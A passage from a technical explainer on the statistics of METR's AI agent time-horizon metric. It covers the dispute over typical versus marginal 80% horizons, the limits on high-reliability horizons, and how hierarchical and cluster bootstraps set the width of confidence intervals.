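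### The dispute over the 80% horizon

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Moss fitted a model in which a task's difficulty depends on both how long it takes humans and a random component. The random component was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

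"80 percent success at ten-minute tasks" can refer to a ten-minute task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical reading, or to a ten-minute task picked at random, which Moss calls the marginal reading. The two readings coincide at 50 percent, where unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out. They differ at 80 percent because the success rate of an agent that already does well on the average task can fall much further on a hard task than it can rise on an easy one.

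Take an agent with a 50% horizon of an hour and a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes, which makes its slope on tasks of average difficulty about 1.33. Give it tasks that take a person 11 minutes, with the spread in difficulty that Moss estimates:

| Difficulty of the 11-minute task | As hard as an average task of | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier | 2.3 minutes | 99% |
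| Average | 11 minutes | 90% |
| One standard deviation harder | 52 minutes | 55% |

The agent's success rate is 35 percentage points lower on the harder task and 9 points higher on the easier one. Averaged over a normal distribution of difficulties, it is about 80%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 21 minutes on the typical reading and 11 minutes on the marginal one.

Moss's own gap is much wider. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Moss's post, and those for Opus 4.5 from Kwa's reply to it.

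| Agent | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss took METR's figures to be typical horizons, and therefore too optimistic for anyone who wants to predict success on a random task.

Kwa and Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the one to want, but disagreed about whether METR had calculated the typical horizon instead. METR never works out the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it cannot compute a typical horizon, and the unusually hard tasks already flatten its curve. Kwa expected a better model that allowed for errors in the human times to give longer marginal 80% horizons than METR's, and typical horizons longer still.

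Moss conceded the main point and called the claim that METR's approach is about the typical task "wrong". Moss still doubted that METR's curve gives a marginal horizon, because calculating one involves averaging over the random differences between tasks, and METR's fit has no such step. Barry answered that this step is necessary only in models that represent the differences explicitly. The title and summary of Moss's post still contain the original claim.

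I think Barry is right about this. The success curve as Nguyen and Fithian define it is already the marginal reading, and it can be estimated in two ways. METR fits a curve directly to all the runs. The alternative is to model each task's difficulty and then average over difficulties. Nguyen and Fithian tried both, and their most elaborate model gives each task its own difficulty and does the averaging that Moss asks for. For the strongest agents, its curves nearly match those of a plain logistic fit in which all agents share a slope. If direct fitting overstated 80% horizons tenfold, the two sets of curves would be far apart for those agents.

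The worked example suggests the same. With a one-hour horizon and Moss's spread of difficulties, it gave a marginal 80% horizon of 11 minutes, not far from METR's 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 0.8 minutes, it predicts 98 percent success, so something besides the spread in difficulty must be lowering Moss's figure. One possible cause is that Moss's model also gives each task its own slope. An agent succeeds about half the time on a task with a slope near zero, even if the agent is far stronger than the task requires, so a modest number of such tasks would keep the average below 80 percent until human times became very short. Kwa, too, was unsure why the marginal figures were so low.

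#### Barry's result and the estimated times

Barry's earlier Bayesian model of the same kind also used the marginal definition but found the opposite. Its 80% horizons for recent leading agents were about twice as long as METR's. Barry warned that part of the increase came from the choice of data, since the 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, and that most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

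Barry's best guess was that the two models disagreed because they handled tasks without measured human times differently. Suppose a researcher estimates that a task takes ten minutes when it really takes forty. Agents will fail it more often than other tasks labeled ten minutes, and a model that uses the estimate as if it were exact will treat it as an unusually hard ten-minute task. Moss's model used a single spread for all tasks, so it counted such errors as real variation in difficulty. Barry modeled estimated and timed tasks separately and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times.

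Whether errors in the time estimates belong in the spread depends on what an 80% horizon is supposed to predict. They should be left out if it is meant to predict success on tasks that really take a person an hour. But a manager deciding what to delegate usually has only a guess at how long a task will take. If the horizon is meant to predict success on tasks guessed to take an hour, the spread should include the errors, and the horizon should be shorter.

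Moss agreed that the estimated times could explain the shorter horizons. The original post had predicted that the gap between typical and marginal horizons would shrink if the model allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Moss added that the public data have only one human time per task, so any answer about 80% horizons would depend heavily on the modeller's prior assumptions.

Even a very large error in the level of the 80% horizons would have a limited effect on forecasts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's typical horizon is about 26 times the marginal one, or 4.7 doublings. With exponential growth and Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, an error of that size would delay Moss's projected date for an 80% horizon of one month by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. If the error is the same factor for every agent, the growth rate doesn't change.

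### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Some work is only worth automating if the agent almost never fails. METR's January note mentions tasks that need a success rate of at least 98 percent because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The horizon formula gives a figure for any success rate, but the figure is of little use at rates this high.

At p = 0.99 the bracket in the formula is 1/99, so the horizon is h × 99^(−1/β). For Opus 4.6, with β = 0.595, that is 19 seconds. It would be 10 seconds with β = 0.55 and 37 seconds with β = 0.65, so changing the slope by less than 10 percent roughly halves or doubles the horizon. The only tasks in the suite this short are the single-step SWAA questions, so they would have to represent all the short jobs someone might give an agent.

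A direct measurement would need far more tasks, about 300 highly diverse ones for each band of task lengths by Kwa's estimate in the January note. An agent that fails 1 percent of tasks has a 74 percent chance of completing 30 without a failure, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to 5 percent. Even if each band covered a factor of ten in human completion time, the range from one second to 30 hours would require five bands and 1,500 tasks, compared with 228 in Time Horizon 1.1.

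Repeated runs can't replace new tasks, because if the suite includes none of the tasks an agent struggles with, running it a thousand times won't reveal them. This is why Kwa insists on diverse tasks.

The scoring would also have to be almost faultless. If 2 percent of the tasks are broken, so that even a correct solution fails, no agent can score above 98 percent at any length, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1 percent of tasks and scores to be faulty. That standard would be hard to meet, because METR has already had to remove or revise 68 of its original 170 tasks, some of them because of scoring errors. Fitting METR's usual curve would conceal the problem, because the curve always rises towards 100 percent as tasks get shorter and would give a 99% horizon even for an agent that never reaches 99 percent at any length.

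METR adds on its results page that the extra tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It still expects horizons at higher reliability to grow much as the others have, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That is weak support, since both trends come from the same fitted curves. If the slope β stayed the same from one agent to the next, the two horizons would necessarily grow at the same rate. A change in slope also affects the 99% horizon far more than the 80% horizon. When β falls from 1 to 0.6, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 4 to 10, while its ratio to the 99% horizon rises from 99 to more than 2,000.

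## Computing intervals with the hierarchical bootstrap

Ideally, METR would measure a horizon's uncertainty by writing hundreds of new task suites of the same kind, running the agent on each and seeing how much the fitted horizon varies. It has only one suite, so it uses the bootstrap, a standard method that builds substitute datasets by drawing at random from the real one. In the basic procedure, described in a lesson from the UCSB Library, many samples are drawn with replacement, each as large as the original dataset. The estimate is calculated on each sample, and the spread of the estimates is used to judge the uncertainty.

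Sampling "with replacement" means putting each item back after drawing it, so a sample can contain one item three times and miss another. Without replacement, every sample would be the original data in a different order. The method works to the extent that the samples differ from the original data in the way the original data differ from the wider population they came from.

METR computes a percentile interval by sorting the bootstrapped horizons and dropping the lowest 2.5 percent and the highest 2.5 percent. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes. METR explained in its January note that 2.5 percent of the random draws happened to contain harder tasks and produced a horizon below that limit.

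### Families, then tasks, then runs

The basic recipe assumes independent items, and the rows of METR's table are far from independent. Six runs at one task tend to agree, and so do tasks in one family. METR therefore draws in three stages:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many families as the suite has, with replacement
    for each family drawn:
        draw as many tasks as it has, with replacement
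        for each task drawn:
            draw as many runs as it has, with replacement
    recompute the family weights
    fit h and β to the resampled table
    store the 50% and 80% horizons
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored horizons
```

Drawing families accounts for METR's choice of which kinds of work to include, drawing tasks for its choice of examples of each kind, and drawing runs for chance variation in the agent's attempts. Time Horizon 1.1 has 79 families. A typical draw includes about 50 of them, some more than once, and omits about 29.

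The interval therefore describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, as METR says in its announcement of the larger suite. This makes it unsuitable for some comparisons. Before switching evaluation software, METR ran five agents on the original tasks with both the old and the new program. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old program and 78 minutes with the new one, and each estimate was well inside the other's interval. But a paired test, which compares the two scores task by task, found that o3 did significantly better with the old program. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks could not explain the difference. METR acknowledges that its three-stage intervals overstate the variation due to runs alone.

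### One draw by hand

Here are four invented families with six tasks between them and three runs per task, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure.

| Family | Task | Human time | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 15 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A2 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B1 | 30 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | C1 | 2 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | C2 | 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | D1 | 8 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 |

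METR's weighted fit to these data gives a 50% horizon of 194 minutes, a slope β of 0.94 and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

Suppose the computer draws the families A, C, C and D, leaving out B. It draws each task once from A, C1 twice from the first C, and C1 and C2 from the second C. It then draws three runs for each of these seven entries.

| Drawn from | Task | Human time | Runs drawn | Successes | Weight |
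|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 15 minutes | 2, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.71 |
| A | A2 | 1 hour | 1, 2, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.71 |
| C, first time | C1 | 2 hours | 3, 1, 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 |
| C, first time | C1 | 2 hours | 2, 3, 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.5 |
| C, second time | C1 | 2 hours | 1, 1, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| C, second time | C2 | 4 hours | 1, 3, 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.5 |
| D | D1 | 8 hours | 3, 3, 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

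The fit to this table gives a 50% horizon of 126 minutes, β = 1.45 and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The 50% horizon is shorter mainly because the hard family C was drawn twice and the runs drawn for D1 happened to include a larger share of failures. The 80% horizon is slightly longer because the curve is steeper. The computer adds these two horizons to the list and repeats the process with a new sample.

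The weights of 0.5 come from treating the two copies of C as one family of four tasks. If each copy counts as a separate family, the weights stay at 0.71 and the horizon is 112 minutes. METR wrote in its March note that it recomputes the weights for every draw, but did not explain how it counts a family drawn twice. Recomputing changes the weights only if copies are pooled in some way, since each copy has as many tasks as the original. One argument for keeping the copies separate is that the second copy of C stands in for a new family METR might have written, and pooling reduces that copy's influence.

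An early version of METR's code skipped this step. METR listed the problem as an open issue, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs", and Kwa and colleagues included it among the real repository issues they used to compare maintainers, contractors and agents. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, the mark for a solution that still needed changes before METR could use it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each scored zero on all five attempts.

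### Why drawing runs alone is not enough

Resampling only the runs, while keeping every task, would give intervals that are far too narrow. An agent's runs at a task tend to all succeed or all fail, so resampling them usually changes nothing. The intervals would reflect only how much the result might vary if METR reran the same agent on the same tasks, which is a much smaller uncertainty than most readers have in mind.

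An average success rate shows the effect of each stage more clearly than a fitted horizon, because the algebra is simple. With F families of m tasks each and r runs per task, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{F}\left(\sigma_{\text{family}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{mr}\right)$$

The three σ² terms measure how much results vary between task families, between tasks in a family, and between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the last term.

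Take 80 families of three tasks, all of the same length, with six runs per task. Suppose the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest, much like METR's GPT-5 example. If half of the variation between tasks is variation between families, all three σ² terms equal 1/12, and the true standard error of the average is 3.8 percentage points. These are the standard errors that different bootstraps would report on average:

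| What the computer redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.7 points |
| Tasks with all their runs, ignoring families | 2.7 points |
| Families with all their tasks and runs | 3.8 points |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 4.2 points |

Redrawing only the runs misses more than four-fifths of the error. Ignoring families misses over a quarter.

METR's three-stage bootstrap, in the last row, makes the interval too wide instead. Drawing whole families already includes the variation between their tasks and runs. Drawing tasks again adds much of that variation a second time, and drawing runs adds the variation between runs once more. In this example, the method counts the variation between families about once, between tasks 1.7 times and between runs 2.5 times, which makes the interval about 10 percent too wide. With larger families whose tasks have little in common, it could be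 up to 40 percent too wide. If every family had a single task, the excess would be tiny, because only the variation between runs would be counted again.

The alternative in the third row is common. Engineers at the job site Indeed call it the cluster bootstrap in *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026). They describe it as probably the most common choice for grouped data and cite a 2007 study by Field and Welsh that supports it with theory and simulation. They also describe a variant that keeps one run per input in each draw, for systems that will get only one attempt in use. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), which compares AI workflows under different token limits, resamples tasks and keeps every observation on each.

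*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the cluster bootstrap to METR's own data, redrawing whole families 1,000 times. Nguyen and Fithian also use the family as their unit when they compute intervals for the difference in accuracy between two curves. The cluster bootstrap looks like the better choice for METR's purpose, but the hierarchical bootstrap's third stage, which redraws runs, has little effect on the interval. In the example, dropping that stage would narrow the interval by less than 2 percent.

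Redrawing single runs assumes that the runs at a task are independent once the task is fixed. If a server fault spoiled every run launched on one afternoon, six failures would contain little more information than one. The cluster bootstrap doesn't need this assumption, because it keeps all the runs at a task together. Zhao tested for such dependence by comparing pairs of runs started close together with pairs from different batches. On Time Horizon 1.1, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09, which shows no sign of dependence. But the test is weak, since in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected it at most 13 percent of the time.

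### When a 95% interval covers 95 percent

The number of families matters more than the number of rows. Suppose family results are normally distributed and the bootstrap resamples whole families to compute a percentile interval for their mean. With 80 families, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 94.5% of the time. That falls to roughly 93% with 20 families, 90% with ten, and 85% with five. A small sample of families tends to understate the spread of the population it came from, and a percentile interval doesn't correct for that.

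Zhao counted 63 to 79 task families with usable data for each agent in Time Horizon 1.1, but only 5 to 49 in the original release.

The effective number of families is smaller when their total weights are unequal. If tasks within a family nearly always succeed or fail together, families with total weights W count as about (ΣW)²/ΣW² equally weighted families. In Time Horizon 1.1, the 66 SWAA questions fall into five families and the other 162 tasks into 74. If all tasks had equal weight, these 79 families would count as at most 42 equally weighted ones. METR's square-root weights raise that maximum to 71.

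Even 71 overstates the number of families that matter for the strongest agents. These agents pass almost every short task, so resampling the short families barely changes their horizons, and most of the uncertainty comes from the long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so they belong to at most 31 families. With about 20 families, the shortfall in coverage and the excess width of the three-stage bootstrap would roughly cancel in the example above, but that would be a coincidence and can't be relied on for a fitted horizon.

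Skewness is another problem. According to the documentation of Ictonyx, a software package for comparing machine-learning models, percentile intervals are adequate for symmetric distributions. Bootstrapped horizons are far from symmetric in minutes, since a fitted curve can put a horizon at 40 hours as easily as at 4. But percentiles depend only on the order of the draws, so computing the interval on their logarithms and converting back gives the same result. The draws therefore only need to be roughly symmetric on a log scale. They usually are for agents in the middle of the suite's range, but for agents near its upper end, the distribution extends further on the upper side even on a log scale.

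For such cases, Ictonyx recommends the BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated), which moves the two cut-off points. Suppose 60 percent of the draws fall below the original estimate instead of half. Because the draws run low, the bias correction uses the 7th and 99th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. A second correction adjusts for skewness. Zhao computed both kinds of interval in the main analysis, but METR describes only the percentile kind.

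Conclusions that depend on exactly where an interval ends are fragile. In *The Organization of Inference*, the interval for one comparison runs from −0.158 to −0.008, which narrowly excludes zero, but a different standard test on the same data gives p = 0.056, which is not quite significant at the 0.05 level.

### Ten thousand draws and one trend line

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 draws for the error bars on their growth trend, which is plenty. The lower limit is the 250th-lowest of the 10,000 horizons, and it will usually lie between the true 2.2nd and 2.8th percentiles. With 1,000 draws, the range is about the 1.5th to the 3.5th. Extra draws reduce only this computational noise, not the uncertainty from having too few tasks. METR's whole analysis requires roughly 300,000 fits, which is what 10,000 draws for each of 30 agents would come to.

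When estimating a trend, it also matters whether the agents share the same bootstrap draws. Kwa and colleagues observe that errors in the horizons are highly correlated across agents, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes all of them look more capable. They checked how much better or worse each agent did at a task than its fitted curve predicts. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of agents.

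When all agents share the same draw of families and tasks, their horizons rise and fall together, so the trend line moves up or down but its slope changes little. Drawing separately for each agent treats their errors as independent, so the slope varies more from draw to draw. This overstates the uncertainty about the growth rate and understates the uncertainty about the overall level.

If two agents' horizons are each uncertain by a factor of two either way, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 with separate draws, but 2.2 with shared draws and errors correlated at 0.38. The uncertainty in the ratio can't be calculated from the two published intervals alone, so overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether one agent is better than another.

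According to METR's March note, the bootstrap is done independently for each agent. This is fine for an interval around one agent's horizon but would be wrong for the trend. Kwa and colleagues describe the three stages but don't specify whether the agents share draws when the trend line is fitted. The command Hilton gives in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* for running METR's code passes one bootstrap file to the fitting step, but that file could hold either shared or independent draws.

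### Draws without a usable horizon

Some draws don't give a sensible horizon. For example, if the computer draws only families A and B, and the runs it picks for A2 are all successes, the agent has passed everything and the curve never falls to 50 percent. Other draws contain only successes up to some task length and only failures beyond it. The best curve is then a vertical drop with an infinite β, and the horizon could be anywhere between the longest task passed and the shortest task failed. The tiny penalty that METR left in its code keeps β finite in this case.

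Rising curves are easier to miss. Suppose a draw contains only C1, with one success in three at two hours, and D1, with two in three at eight hours. The fitted curve rises with task length and passes through 50 percent at four hours. The usual formula returns an ordinary-looking horizon of four hours, even though the curve predicts success rates below 50 percent on shorter tasks and above 50 percent on longer ones. A program has to check the sign of β to detect this.

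The same failure can occur with real data. GPT-2 succeeds only on SWAA questions, which make up five of the 50 families that Zhao counts in the original release. About one draw in 200 will contain none of those five families, so GPT-2 will have no successes in it.

At the other end of the scale, problems arise when a fitted curve crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest task. If an agent passes 70 percent of eight-hour tasks in a bootstrap draw, its horizon is 33 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 135 hours with a slope of 0.3. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to help choose between these estimates.

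Discarding draws that have no crossing at any plausible task length biases the interval, making it narrower when the agent is too strong for the suite to measure. If 400 of 10,000 draws have no crossing because the agent did too well, discarding them makes the upper limit the 97.5th percentile of the remaining 9,600, which is only the 93.6th percentile of the full set.

A better rule is to rank the draws, because percentiles depend only on their order. A draw whose curve crosses 50 percent beyond 30 hours can go at the top of the list without an exact value. If the curve is flat or rises, the best-fitting curve that never rises is flat, so the draw goes at the top if the agent's weighted success rate is above half and at the bottom if it is below. If more than 2.5 percent of the draws fall beyond the longest task, the upper limit should be reported as "more than 30 hours".

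Zhao is stricter and checks every draw for a complete split between successes and failures, a fit that doesn't converge, and a curve that doesn't fall. When more than 5% of an agent's draws fail these checks, Zhao flags the interval and excludes it from all counts. In the main analysis, GPT-2 was the only one of the 33 agents from the original release to exceed that limit. METR's March note describes no such check for its bootstrap. In a separate exercise, METR added random errors to the human times and refitted several kinds of curve. Some of the most flexible curves for Claude Opus 4.6 never crossed 50%, and METR gave no 50% horizon for that method.

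## How wide the intervals are and why

Most of METR's intervals run from about half the estimated horizon to about twice it, but those for the strongest agents are much wider. The table lists 50% horizons for agents released from 2024 onwards and also gives each end of the interval as a ratio to the estimate.

| Agent | Suite and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
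|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0, January 2026 | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 to 18.1 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1, January 2026 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 1.1, January 2026 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1, January 2026 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1, January 2026 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
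| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.0, November 2025 | 162 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1, February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | 2.4 | 6.8 |

Most of these figures come from METR's announcement of the larger suite. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max row is from METR's evaluation report on that agent, and Aigazine reported the Opus 4.6 figures. All of them predate the correction of the regularisation mistake. That correction lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 to 12 hours.

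The interval for o3 covers 1.4 doublings, and the one for Opus 4.6 covers four. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the o3 interval spans six months of progress and the Opus 4.6 interval spans 17. In METR's January note, Kwa reported having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The interval limits also change when METR recalculates them. For Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, METR has published upper limits of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 162 to 173 minutes, and its upper limit rose from 350 to 411 minutes.

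### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

METR does not derive the limit, but the task lengths explain why it is needed. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, less than twice the 16-hour limit. With Mythos Preview's horizon of 17.4 hours and slope of 0.8, the fitted curve predicts 39 percent success at 30 hours. The suite therefore has no tasks that such an agent would fail nearly every time, so there is little data to constrain the curve at long task lengths. The human times for most of the longest tasks are also estimates, not measurements.

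The lower end of the interval is more trustworthy in such cases. For Opus 4.6 it was six hours, and the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that.

Measuring stronger agents requires longer tasks, which METR added in its November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that agents such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so an estimate that long from the older suite would have been an extrapolation.

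### Why the upper end stretches further

A small change in the slope moves a strong agent's horizon a long way, as the regularisation mistake showed. Flattening the slope also raises the horizon more than steepening it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose two agents both have β = 0.6, and their log-odds lines pivot at a human time of 15 minutes when the slope changes.

| Slope β | Horizon of the weaker agent | Horizon of the stronger agent |
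|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| 0.6 | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.5 | 79 minutes | 26 hours |

Making the slope, β, steeper by 0.1 divides the stronger agent's horizon by 1.7, while making it shallower by 0.1 multiplies the horizon by 2.2. The effects are unequal because the distance from the pivot to the horizon, on a log scale, is proportional to 1/β, which grows faster as β falls than it shrinks as β rises. The weaker agent's horizon is close to the pivot, so both changes are small and the difference between them hardly matters.

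The lack of very long tasks adds to the imbalance. If a bootstrap draw contains tasks the agent does badly on, the curve crosses 50 percent at a few hours, where there are results on both sides. If the draw contains tasks it does well on, the crossing can move past 30 hours, where there are no failures to lower the estimate.

METR's larger suite provides a partial test of this explanation because it has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. In the recalculated figures for Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, while the ratio of the estimate to the lower limit fell only from 2.6 to 1.9.

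### How the slope sets the width

A short calculation gives the approximate width of an interval. Suppose an agent attempts K unrelated tasks whose human times are all close to its 50% horizon, and it either always solves or always fails each one. The share of tasks it solves then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{K}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{K}}$$

At the horizon, the success curve falls by β/4 for each unit of ln t. An error of δ in the success rate therefore moves ln h by 4δ/β, which gives

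$$\text{SE}(\ln h) \approx \frac{4}{\beta} \times \frac{1}{2\sqrt{K}} = \frac{2}{\beta\sqrt{K}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Converted back from logarithms, this is a factor of exp(3.92/(β√K)) above and below the estimate.

| Tasks near the horizon | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
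| 120 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

When the slope is shallow, an agent's success rate is nearly the same at very different task lengths, so a small error in the rate leads to a large error in the horizon. Narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.5 each way would take about 94 tasks near the horizon if the slope β is 1, and 260 if it is 0.6. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in total, spread across all lengths.

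The formula is only an approximation, but it does fairly well on the two intervals for Opus 4.5. The number of tasks of eight hours or more, a rough stand-in for K, rose from 14 to 31 in the new suite, and the slope implied by the two published horizons rose from 0.58 to 0.68. Together these changes should have narrowed the interval from 3.5 doublings to 2.0, and the actual width is 2.1.

In a real suite, few tasks lie exactly at the horizon, and the others provide less information about it. If the curve predicts success on a task with probability p, that task provides 4p(1 − p) times as much information as a task at the horizon. This factor is 0.64 when predicted success is 80 percent and 0.04 when it is 99 percent.

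This partly makes up for a shallow slope, because predicted success stays away from 0 and 1 over a wider range of human times and more tasks become informative. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread on the log scale, with g of them per unit of ln t, and extend far enough in both directions. They are then worth 4g/β tasks at the horizon, and the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}(\ln h) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{g\beta}}$$

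Lowering β from 1 to 0.6 widens this interval by 29 percent on a log scale. If K stayed fixed, it would widen by 67 percent.

An agent near the top of the suite benefits less from this, because the suite lacks many of the tasks that would be informative about it. Having to estimate the slope also widens its interval more. The next table applies the standard-error formulas for logistic regression to an idealised version of Time Horizon 1.1, with 162 unrelated tasks spread evenly between one minute and 30 hours.

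| Agent | Factor each way if the slope is known | Factor each way if the slope is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hour horizon, β = 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12-hour horizon, β = 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

For the agent with a two-hour horizon, having to estimate the slope barely widens the interval, because an error in the slope tilts the line around a point close to the horizon. The resulting factor is close to the 1.6 and 1.7 that METR published for o3. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the factor of 2.5 is close to the 2.4 on the lower side of METR's first interval for Opus 4.6. The formulas can't also match the much larger published factor of 6.8 on the upper side, because they always give intervals that are symmetrical on a log scale.

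### How few tasks decide a result

The best agents of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in this range and argues that people were basing investment decisions and research priorities on far too little data.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon depended heavily on its failures at tasks of two to four hours. There were only six such tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests in which the solver breaks into a practice system. If the tasks were unrelated, an agent with an even chance at each would fail all six one time in 64. But an agent that is bad at one contest is probably bad at others. If the six tasks carry only as much information as three unrelated ones, the chance of failing them all is one in eight, so the failures are weak evidence that the agent's success rate at that length was below half.

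The post suggests that Anthropic held back on training for cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If so, that policy on one subject would have shortened its agent's horizon for software work in general. Conversely, a developer that trains heavily on security contests and machine-learning tasks will lengthen its agent's measured horizon, whether or not it is targeting METR's HCAST tasks, whose descriptions are public.

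A single task still has a limited effect. With 14 tasks between one and four hours, there are about ten per unit of ln t, so solving one more lengthens the horizon by roughly 10 percent if the slope stays the same. One commenter on the post gives figures for the original suite that agree with this. Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent on average and GPT-5 scored 70 percent, a gap of eight or nine tasks out of 170. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice as long, or about 9 percent longer per task, compounded.

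A METR employee replied that the exponential growth in horizons doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The employee had refitted each agent's results with a straight line in log time and still found exponential growth, although some of the fits were very bad and the error bars were huge. On this account, the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and agents' raw scores rise at a steady rate. In another reply, someone who co-wrote the original METR paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons for caution. Neither person disputed that any one agent's horizon depends on few tasks.

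#### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

METR found a more recent example when it checked whether agents do better on tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. These tasks make up about 15 percent of Time Horizon 1.1: one SWAA question, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR refitted the curves without them in its March note, most agents' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

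METR then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older agent didn't always solve.

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a chat model by reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
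| Find a formula that fits data | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Answer a local research question | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

METR treats Opus 4.6's high scores on these tasks as legitimate, rather than the result of having seen the solutions during training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the agent had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These tasks also all reward gradual optimisation, such as making a program faster or a score higher, and Opus 4.6 does unusually well on other tasks of that type. METR takes the result as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

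The 7-hour figure is still inside the first interval METR published for Opus 4.6, which began at six hours. But the bootstrap rarely leaves out all five RE-Bench tasks. If each task is its own family, this happens in only about one in 175 draws from the 79 families. Someone who wants to use Opus 4.6 for work unlike RE-Bench has a reason to prefer the shorter horizon, but couldn't tell that from the interval alone.

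### Why extra runs help so little

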